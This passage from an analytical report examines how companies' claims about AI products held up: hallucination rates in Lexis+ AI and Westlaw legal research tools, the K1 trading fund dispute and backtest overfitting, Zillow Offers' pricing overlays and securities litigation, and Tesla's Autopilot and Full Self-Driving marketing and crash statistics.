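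Different grading could be a bigger factor. Magesh and colleagues counted a correct answer as hallucinated if its citation did not support it, and a company might reasonably call the same answer accurate. Thomson Reuters may also have treated incomplete answers differently, but counting all of them as accurate would raise Westlaw's score only to 67%. Thomson Reuters published neither its questions nor its grades, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions by August 2024, and even at the company's own figure of 90% accuracy, about 150,000 of the answers would be inaccurate.

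On 1 June 2024, LexisNexis published *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), claiming in the headline that its product gave accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of a Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers had added results for Westlaw's tool two days earlier, and Lexis+ AI's accuracy rate was about one and a half times that tool's.

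### What a "linked legal citation" guarantees

LexisNexis defended its claim by saying that people had misread it. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites that the researchers had taken a wider view of hallucination than the company did, and that the important word in the promise was "linked". A link meant that the user could open the source, and the company had been unable to validate any citation without one. When it released a new version of the tool that April, LexisNexis had already said that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

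Researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case with a real citation, but a different judge wrote the opinion and other courts had rarely cited it. Confirming that the case exists would not reveal the error. A reader would also have to check whether the case supports the answer.

LexisNexis may have had good grounds for promising that linked cases exist. If the software adds a link only when it finds the case in the company's database, every linked case is real. But the researchers mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025. If any of those citations had links, even this narrow promise was false.

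But the narrow promise that cited sources exist is of little use to a lawyer. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, would satisfy it. LexisNexis went further and told lawyers that they could rely on the sources behind its answers "with confidence". Yet Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State*, a Missouri case, for a law against camping on state land without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down.

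Thomson Reuters could have meant something similarly narrow. Right after his "nearly zero" remark, Dahn said the company didn't often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". By August 2024 he was arguing against using the word "hallucination", because people often use it only for fabrications. He wrote that customers would be at least as worried about real cases that were wrong for the question. In saying so, he conceded most of what the researchers had said about the definition.

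Dahn mainly argued that errors do little harm if lawyers read the sources, as they should with any research tool. Even with an error rate of 1%, he wrote, lawyers would have to check every answer. He also said that customers found the tool saved them hours, and the researchers agreed that such products can be valuable as a first step. But checking is harder than he suggests, because Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software was suppressing citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, lawyers would have no source to check for the claims most likely to be false.

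### Newer products and a sanctioned lawyer

The rates from 2024 are out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one, and Pfeifer said the new version fixed many of the problems. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns lawyers to read the study with caution for this reason. In mid-2026 Thomson Reuters opened early access to a rebuilt CoCounsel, which runs on Anthropic's Claude.

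Newer advertising puts more emphasis on lawyers being able to check the answers. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI in Courts* promises "verifiable citations" in every answer, and the company calls the rebuilt CoCounsel "fiduciary-grade", meaning among other things that a lawyer can trace each citation to a source and read it. This is a more careful promise than "does not make up facts". However, *The Weekly Inference*, a column from the law firm Steptoe, notes that a link doesn't show that the source supports the sentence or remains good law.

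Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, used an earlier version of CoCounsel for two briefs appealing his client's sentence for drug trafficking. The Sixth Circuit judges became suspicious partly because one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". According to their opinion, *United States v. Farris* (2026), the briefs cited real authorities but attributed to them three quotations they did not contain. The briefs also stated that the court had reversed a heavier sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld that sentence.

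Howe admitted that a member of his staff had used CoCounsel to write the first drafts, and that he had spent six hours on the main one without properly checking it. The court relied on his admission, rather than any test of the software, to explain where the errors came from. Citing Magesh and colleagues, the judges warned lawyers to be careful even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. They held that Howe was not excused by the fact that the cases he cited were real. The court denied him his fee for the appeal, removed him from the case, and referred him for possible discipline. Thomson Reuters was not a party, and the court ordered nothing against it.

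## Automated trading: the K1 fund and Zillow Offers

Until the outcome is known, someone who doubts a forecast of share or house prices has to rely on what the company behind it says about its tests and results, whereas a lawyer who doubts an AI tool's answer can look up the case it cites. Two companies staked large sums on such forecasts. Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, traded a client's money using a system called K1. Zillow, which runs one of the largest American property websites, bought thousands of homes at prices that its algorithms helped to set.

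### What Tyndaris said about K1

In March 2017 Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris had lunch in Dubai with Samathur Li Kin-kan, the son of a Hong Kong property billionaire, and described a fund that would run entirely on AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), the fund, K1, would search news and social media to gauge investors' mood, use that to predict American share prices, and send orders to a broker. Li liked the idea at once. He wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, and so without emotion or bias.

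Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which draws on both sides' court papers, reports that Tyndaris said it had put K1 through extensive backtesting and live testing. Backtesting simulates how a trading strategy would have done on past data. Costa also showed Li simulations in which K1 made double-digit returns. The two men later disagreed about how thorough the backtesting had been.

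Trading began on 19 December 2017, according to Bloomberg's *'Captain Magic' Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*. The account grew to $2.5 billion, and the plan was to double it. Li's own cash made up $250 million of this and the rest was credit from Citigroup, so a 1% loss on the account would cost Li 10% of that cash.

On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would rise, and ordered $1.5 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the index. New figures then showed that inflation had risen faster than expected, and the index fell. The fall triggered a stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses. The stop-loss was 1.4%, or $21 million on a $1.5 billion position, and the actual loss was $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours, but Li had lost about 8% of the cash in a day. Li's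 company told Tyndaris to stop trading, by which time the total loss was about $22 million.

### The claim, the counterclaim and the settlement

Tyndaris sued Li's company, VWM, in the High Court in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that it had invested because Tyndaris misrepresented what K1 could do.

The sharpest disagreement was over the stop-loss. Li alleged Tyndaris had promised that K1 would set the level each day, using its "deep-learning capability" and market conditions such as volatility. Li's lawyers called the 1.4% level "crude and inappropriate". Costa denied making the promise and claimed to have told Li that people would set the level.

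The two sides also disagreed about how often K1 would trade. Li had expected it to pick the best moments during the day, but it made at most one trade each morning and on some days none. Costa's lawyers replied that trading on several signals was a goal for later. Li's lawyers alleged that Costa had credited K1's technicians with work on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Daniel Mattes founded 42.cx, the Austrian company that wrote the software. He told Bloomberg that none of the scientists advising the company had worked on Deep Blue. One had written a Soviet chess program in the 1960s, but he said he had not worked on K1 specifically.

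Mattes also said that K1 was never designed to set a stop-loss. It produced one sentiment signal for entering a position and another for leaving or changing it, and Tyndaris decided how to act on them. This supports Costa's account of how K1 worked but does not show what Costa told Li. If Costa did promise that K1 would set stop-losses, then by Mattes's account the promise was false from the start. Mattes had a reason, however, to blame Tyndaris for the losses.

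Tyndaris denied exaggerating K1's abilities and said it had never guaranteed that the strategy would make money. The lack of a guarantee is a weaker defence against Li than against an investor unhappy only about losing money, because Li complained that the product was different from the one Tyndaris had described.

The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so no court decided what Tyndaris had promised, how K1 worked or how well Tyndaris had tested it. But even a careful backtest with excellent results would have given Li weaker evidence than it appeared to.

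### Why a backtest is weak evidence

Investors often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns

The standard deviation measures how widely returns vary around their average. A strategy that earns 8% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 16%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

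Suppose a firm tests 100 strategies that are all worthless, meaning that their true average return is no better than cash. Each one's measured ratio will still differ from zero by luck. With T years of data, the measured ratios roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√T, which for one year is 1. Call the chance that one strategy scores below x Φ(x). If the strategies are independent, the chance that all 100 score below x is Φ(x)^100. The best of them is equally likely to land above or below x when

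Φ(x)^100 = 0.5

This gives Φ(x) ≈ 0.993 and x ≈ 2.46. The average score of the best strategy is slightly higher, about 2.5. The table shows how this lucky score changes with the number of strategies and the amount of data.

| Worthless strategies tried | Average best ratio, 1 year of data | Average best ratio, 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

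In practice a firm tries many variants of a few ideas. Their results move together, so luck has less effect than the table suggests. But Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) note that a computer can easily try millions or even billions of versions of a strategy and keep the best. They call the result backtest overfitting, which means that the chosen version fits accidents in the past data that won't recur.

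The same backtest can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many strategies the firm tried. If it tried one and got a ratio of 2.5 on a year of data, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a worthless strategy would do that well only about one time in 160. If it tried 100 worthless strategies, at least one would reach 2.5 nearly half the time. Investors need to know that number, but analysts rarely report it, as Bailey, Borwein and colleagues point out in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014).

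*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) demonstrates the problem with a simulated price that moved up or down at random each day, so no strategy could have had real merit. The researchers looked for the best rule for when to buy and how long to hold, such as buying on the 12th of each month and selling five days later. The winning rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on the first 400 days and −1.02 on the next 400.

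Real strategies also do much worse after the backtest. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* describes a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live performance than in the backtest, a drop that would reduce a ratio of 1.5 to about 0.4. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) mentions the common rule of thumb of halving the backtested ratio, but that would still have overstated the live performance of most of the banks' strategies.

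In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared 888 trading strategies' backtests with their performance on later data to see whether better backtests predicted better results. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later data covered June 2015 to February 2016. Individual measures of backtested performance explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later performance, and strategies with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to have slightly lower returns afterwards.

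Eight months is a short time to judge a strategy, so this result is weaker evidence against backtests than it looks. Luck alone gives the annual Sharpe ratio measured over that period a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure), even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 14% of the variation in the measured ratios, though the backtests explained far less than that.

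Live testing avoids overfitting, since no one can tune a strategy to prices that don't exist yet, but it takes a long time to distinguish a good strategy from a lucky one. In a three-month live test, a worthless strategy would show an annualized Sharpe ratio above 2 about one time in six. Li could have learned much from K1's live test only if the test had run for years or K1 had been extraordinarily good.

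K1's losses are also weak evidence about whether it could read the market's mood. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good, still loses money in about a third of two-month periods. Li's account was short-lived, and most of its loss came from one trade on one day. The stronger complaint was about the stop-loss. If Tyndaris set stop-losses one way in its backtest and another way when trading Li's money, the simulated returns were for a different strategy.

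An outside investor could hardly have checked any of this. Marcus Storr, who chose hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, told Bloomberg, "We can't judge the codes." He judged the people and their research capacity instead. Even without reading code, Li could have asked Tyndaris how many versions of K1 it had tried, what stop-loss the simulations used and how long the live test had lasted.

### Zillow's better pricing models

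Zillow's website shows an estimated value, the Zestimate, for homes across the United States. In 2018 the company began buying homes through a new business, Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to owners, renovated the homes and resold them. Zillow told investors that its experience with pricing algorithms gave it an advantage. To make a profit, it had to forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later. It had to offer enough that owners wouldn't sell to someone else, but not so much that it would lose money on the resale.

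By early 2021 Zillow Offers was buying fewer homes than its competitors, but it then more than doubled its purchases in a single quarter. According to the *Brief in Opposition* by Hagens Berman, a law firm representing investors who are suing Zillow, the company told investors on 5 August 2021 that the record number of purchases was "a direct reflection" of, among other things, "the progress we have made in strengthening our pricing models". Zillow also credited strong demand from homeowners.

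The investors allege instead that the purchases rose because managers raised the algorithm's prices. The trial judge's order, which accompanies the Ninth Circuit's *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), summarizes their complaint. The complaint draws partly on information from former Zillow employees. Zillow had always combined the algorithm's price with advice from human pricing analysts. In 2021, the investors allege, it launched Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up with its competitors, and managers began adding "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices across the whole system. On a home that the algorithm priced at $400,000, the largest overlay would have added $28,000 to the offer.

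Record purchases were poor evidence of better pricing even without overlays. More owners accept when a company corrects offers that were too low, but also when it overpays. A company can overpay even if its valuations are right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the algorithm values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. The first owner refuses and the second accepts, so the company buys only the home it overvalued. To show that its models had improved, Zillow needed to compare their forecasts with the prices at which homes later resold. Many of the homes bought in the record quarter had not yet resold by 5 August.

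People can have good reason to adjust a model's output. If managers know that prices in a city are rising faster than the model predicts, a correction may make the offers more accurate. But the results then come from the model and the managers together, and outsiders who don't know about the adjustment will credit the model with all of them. If the overlays caused most of the growth in purchases, Zillow's statement could mislead investors even if the models had improved. Li had a similar complaint about K1, saying he had expected a machine to set the fund's stop-loss.

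### The end of Zillow Offers

On 18 October 2021 Zillow stopped buying homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of workers and supplies. The investors allege that Project Ketchup helped create the backlog by cutting contractors' pay and the amount of work on each home, after which many contractors turned Zillow down. On 31 October the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow had listed many of its homes for less than it had paid.

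Zillow announced two days later that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive told investors that the company had been unable to predict prices to "a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business to be in". The share price fell by about 23.5%. According to the judge's summary, Zillow admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes and expected a write-down, a cut in the value at which its accounts listed them, of up to $569 million. The average loss was therefore up to

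$569,000,000 / 18,000 ≈ $31,600 per home

Zillow was also reportedly planning to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. If those homes were typical, the write-down was 7% to 8% of a home's price.

Hagens Berman points out that the pricing error, which the chief executive said had reached 7% in some cases, was about the same as the largest overlay. This fits the investors' account but doesn't prove it. The 7% overlay was a maximum, so the average was presumably lower and would explain only part of the loss. A slowdown in the housing market after Zillow bought the homes could have produced errors of the same size, and so could the cost of holding unrenovated homes. Zillow's records should make it possible to separate these causes if they show the algorithm's price, the overlay and the resale price for each home.

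### Zillow's defence and the courts

Zillow argues that it claimed only "progress" on its pricing models and never said that they were highly accurate. According to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026), Zillow also says that press and analyst reports had already quantified its pricing problems seven times without moving the share price. The article also reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supporting Zillow argue that a company reporting progress on a problem is admitting that the problem exists. In an earlier attempt to have the case dismissed, Zillow said that it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" of the business "from day one", according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

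These are reasonable answers to the charge that Zillow promised accurate forecasts, since a model can improve a great deal and still be too inaccurate to risk billions of dollars on. But Zillow also told investors that the progress had helped to cause the record purchases, and investors couldn't learn from a warning about pricing risk that managers were raising the offers. Whether Zillow was justified in crediting the progress depends mainly on how many owners would have accepted the algorithm's price without an overlay.

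The courts have not yet reached that question. An investor sued in November 2021, and in December 2022 the trial judge refused to dismiss the case. In August 2024 the judge let investors who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 sue as a group. Such a group may rely on a presumption that the share price reflected the company's public statements. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statements had no effect on the price.

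Zillow appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. It argued that it had not revealed the use of manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period in question, so this news could not have caused the earlier falls in its share price. In making this argument, Zillow seems to accept that it used overlays. On 26 September 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the investors. The judges held that a later disclosure need not mirror the earlier statement. Zillow had spoken of progress in its pricing models, and a few months later it closed the business because it could not forecast prices. The judges found that the two sets of statements "matched enough". They decided only that the case could go ahead as a class action, not whether Zillow had misled anyone.

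Zillow then asked the Supreme Court, in *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026), to review the ruling. Its supporters included former officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, who argued that a gap between a company's past optimism and its later results does not amount to fraud. They are right that such a gap alone is not fraud, which is why the overlays matter so much to the investors' case. The court denied the petition on 5 October 2026, which leaves the group action in place. The trial is due to begin on 13 September 2027.

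### Opendoor's settlement

Investors in Opendoor, a competitor of Zillow Offers that stayed in the business, filed a similar lawsuit alleging that the company had misled them about its pricing algorithm. The group included people who bought shares linked to the filings for the 2020 merger that took the company public or for a 2021 share sale. Opendoor agreed to pay $39 million, and a federal judge in Arizona gave final approval on 7 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). The investors' lead lawyers received $9.75 million of this in fees and about $503,000 for expenses. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether Opendoor's statements about its algorithm were true.

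## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's crash record, like Zillow's home purchases, reflects both software and human judgement, because the driver also helps to avoid crashes. Tesla sells driver-assistance software, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. An automated driving system does all the driving while it is switched on, and nobody in the car has to supervise.

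The engineering body SAE International grades driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5. The systems Tesla sells to car owners are Level 2, which is driver assistance. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, the level reflects who is responsible for watching the road, not how capable the software is. Even if a Level 2 car drove for hours without a mistake, its driver would still have to watch the road the whole time.

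Autopilot, the older product, combined automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and was meant for highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla has developed since 2020, also handles city streets, including traffic lights and turns at junctions. Tesla has vouched for these products with names and marketing text that suggest the car drives itself, and with statistics on how rarely its cars crash.

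### The names and the California ruling

From May 2021 Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", describing a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published the text and still cannot.

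Tesla could partly defend its wording, since a company can design a system to do something that the system can't do yet. But a buyer could easily take the sentence as a description of the product on sale. To support that reading, Tesla needed evidence that its cars could make such trips unsupervised, and Tesla itself warned drivers that the cars could not.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision in November. The judge found that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The ruling placed Tesla's names in an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

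The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" in its marketing. Tesla dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. On 17 February the DMV announced that Tesla had complied and would keep both licences.

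Tesla has sued the DMV to overturn the decision, in a complaint dated 13 February, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Tesla argues that the agency produced no evidence of actual confusion among Californian consumers. It also says that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they require supervision, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. No ruling on the suit had been reported by early December 2026.

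The first argument has some force, because a survey could help show whether a name misleads people. The second is weaker, because a warning that the car can't drive itself contradicts a name like "Full Self-Driving", and the driver has to decide which to believe.

In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that buyers suing Tesla over similar claims could not do so as a group. The court reasoned that nothing proved all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

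### Autopilot crashes and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half, often because another driver was at fault or the data were inadequate. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

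For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them, that time was at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 500 feet. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

Autopilot was supposed to check that drivers were paying attention, and these drivers had met its requirements. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that drivers could so easily leave to do the driving, and that Tesla was an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems. It also criticized the name "Autopilot", which it thought could lead drivers to trust the system too much, whereas competitors used words like "assist" and "team". The investigation did not measure how much of the inattention came from the name and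 how much from the car's design.

The 211 crashes also cannot show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. That would require a crash rate based on reliable counts of crashes and miles, which Tesla could not supply. Tesla learned of a crash automatically only if the car had a mobile connection and an intact antenna, and it mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

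In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million, to strengthen the controls against misuse. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked, citing further crashes and its own preliminary tests of repaired cars. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so drivers who didn't want to be supervised could avoid that part.

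### The Benavides verdict and Tesla's defence

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* breaks this down into $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out, in support of Tesla, that the jury still considered McGee primarily responsible.

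In its motion to throw out the verdict, Tesla argued that jurors should not have heard past statements about autonomy by its chief executive, Elon Musk (Hawkins, in *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict*). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, listed the company's appeal as pending before the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

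Tesla's main defence is that McGee caused the crash and had accepted responsibility from the first day. According to Carrier Management (2026), Tesla often makes a similar argument when sued over serious accidents, citing its warnings that drivers must supervise the car. The argument is a good one about McGee, who wasn't looking at the road, but it is less convincing as a general defence, because NHTSA found the same inattention in many other crashes and called it foreseeable. Even when a driver is at fault for trusting a system too much, the company can also be at fault for encouraging that trust.

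### Federal inquiries into Full Self-Driving

By March 2026, NHTSA had three open inquiries into FSD, according to Electrek. One covers 58 incidents of traffic violations, such as running red lights and crossing into oncoming lanes. Another covers how Tesla reports crashes. The third concerns whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust blinds its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

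The visibility inquiry covers about 2.4 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla has since updated the software that detects such conditions. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

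Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the loss of camera performance from glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it. In July 2026 the agency asked for the test results and for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). Tesla had begun switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a use for radar, but it doesn't show what the company knew about the risks of removing it. NHTSA has not yet decided whether FSD has a safety defect.

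### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla has published miles-per-crash comparisons for years. According to Hareyan, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use for the third quarter of 2025, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Tesla's figure combined Autopilot with FSD, and Autopilot was designed for highways, where crashes are less common.

In November 2025 Tesla published separate figures for FSD and defined its terms for the first time (*Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). A "major" collision sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A "minor" one sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles with FSD, or one per 5.1 million miles, and advertised "7x fewer" major collisions (Tesla North,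 *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*, 2025).

Tesla's 2026 figures give FSD an even larger advantage over the average American vehicle, about eightfold. Electrek reports the FSD figure, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports the other figures. Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

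| Vehicles | Miles per major collision | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All US vehicles | 660,000 | |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 855,000 | 1.3 |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.6 |
| Teslas using FSD | 5.3 million | 2.4 |

On these figures, someone driving a modern Tesla without FSD already does more than three times as well as the US average. Only the remaining factor of 2.4 could be due to FSD. Even that factor compares a driver alone with a driver helped by software, so it can't show that the software alone drives better than a person. Tesla's chief financial officer nevertheless reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, according to a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

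### How road type can distort a comparison

Suppose every car has one crash per million highway miles and four per million city miles, whoever or whatever is driving. These numbers are invented. People use a driving system for 90% of its miles on highways, while the comparison group does 40% of its miles there. The crash rates per million miles are:

System: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

Comparison group: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8

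The system has had no effect on crashes, but it appears to cut them by more than half because of confounding. A third factor, here the type of road, affects both how much people use the system and how often they crash.

Tesla's *Article 39* gives enough detail to correct for much of this. It covers North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars in the table have active safety features. Arterials are major through roads, and urban collectors are busy streets within towns.

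| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Over all roads, manually driven cars had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as cars using FSD. If the FSD cars had crashed at the manual rate on each type of road, they would have had about 750 major collisions. They had 382, so adjusting for road type reduces the ratio from 2.5 to about 2.0. Road type therefore explains part of the difference, but FSD had a lower rate of major collisions on every type of road.

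This is the best evidence Tesla has offered for FSD, and outsiders have had some chance to check it. Tesla says it audited the data over several months with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. But Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the drive, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when driving is easier. The FSD figures also cover only cars with recent hardware, while the manual group seems to include older ones. Studies of Waymo's driverless taxis, by contrast, match the human benchmark more closely to the places where the taxis drive.

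Tesla's early European figures also show a lower collision rate with FSD. From April to July 2026, cars using FSD had no collisions in 26 million highway miles in five countries, EVWire reports, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 267 million. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit for FSD is about 0.12 collisions per million miles, compared with a rate of 0.33 for manual driving. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may again reflect when drivers chose to use the system.

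### Crash definitions and vehicle age

The comparison with the US average is much weaker, because the two figures cover different crashes. Tesla counts airbag deployments in its own cars. For the national figure, it counts vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle was towed away, and many of those crashes set off no airbags. Tesla says this was the closest match among the federal databases it considered. In their letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal reply that federal data include a separate category for airbag deployments.

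Reuters found that Tesla's safety statistics were inflated by a factor of three, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. If that correction applies to the figure of 660,000 miles between major collisions for the average US vehicle, the corrected figure would be about 2 million miles, nearly as far as a modern Tesla driven manually. FSD's advantage over the average vehicle would fall from eightfold to less than threefold.

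The comparison also favours Tesla because its cars are newer. The average vehicle on North American roads is more than 12 years old, and many old cars lack automatic emergency braking. A fairer test would compare Teslas with other makers' cars of the same age. Unreported crashes bias the comparison against Tesla, which cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

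The national figure for minor collisions is even less reliable. Instead of counting these collisions, Tesla multiplied its estimate for major ones by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. The claim of "7x fewer minor collisions" is therefore not independent evidence, because any error in the estimate for major collisions carries over to it.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes over six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. This probably affects a minority of cases, because in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, 43 of 55 crashes that followed an accidental steering override happened within five seconds of the override.

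Outsiders can't settle these questions, because NHTSA does not routinely require companies to report how far their cars drive. The senators wrote in their letter that Tesla is also the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crash reports. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let investigators calculate crash rates themselves.

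### The robotaxi record

Passengers in Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying customers in Austin, Texas, in 2025, do not supervise the driving, so the service is closer to a test of the software than FSD in a customer's car is. Fortune (2026) reports that by February 2026 the robotaxis had been in 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. The article compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. Compared with an estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles, the rate is eight times as high.

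These ratios have some of the same faults as Tesla's. Robotaxi companies must report slight impacts that would not count as minor collisions under Tesla's definition, and the robotaxis drive in a city, while the average driver also uses highways. With only fourteen crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, even if the mileage estimate is right. The record neither proves that the robotaxis are worse than human drivers nor supports a claim that they are several times safer.

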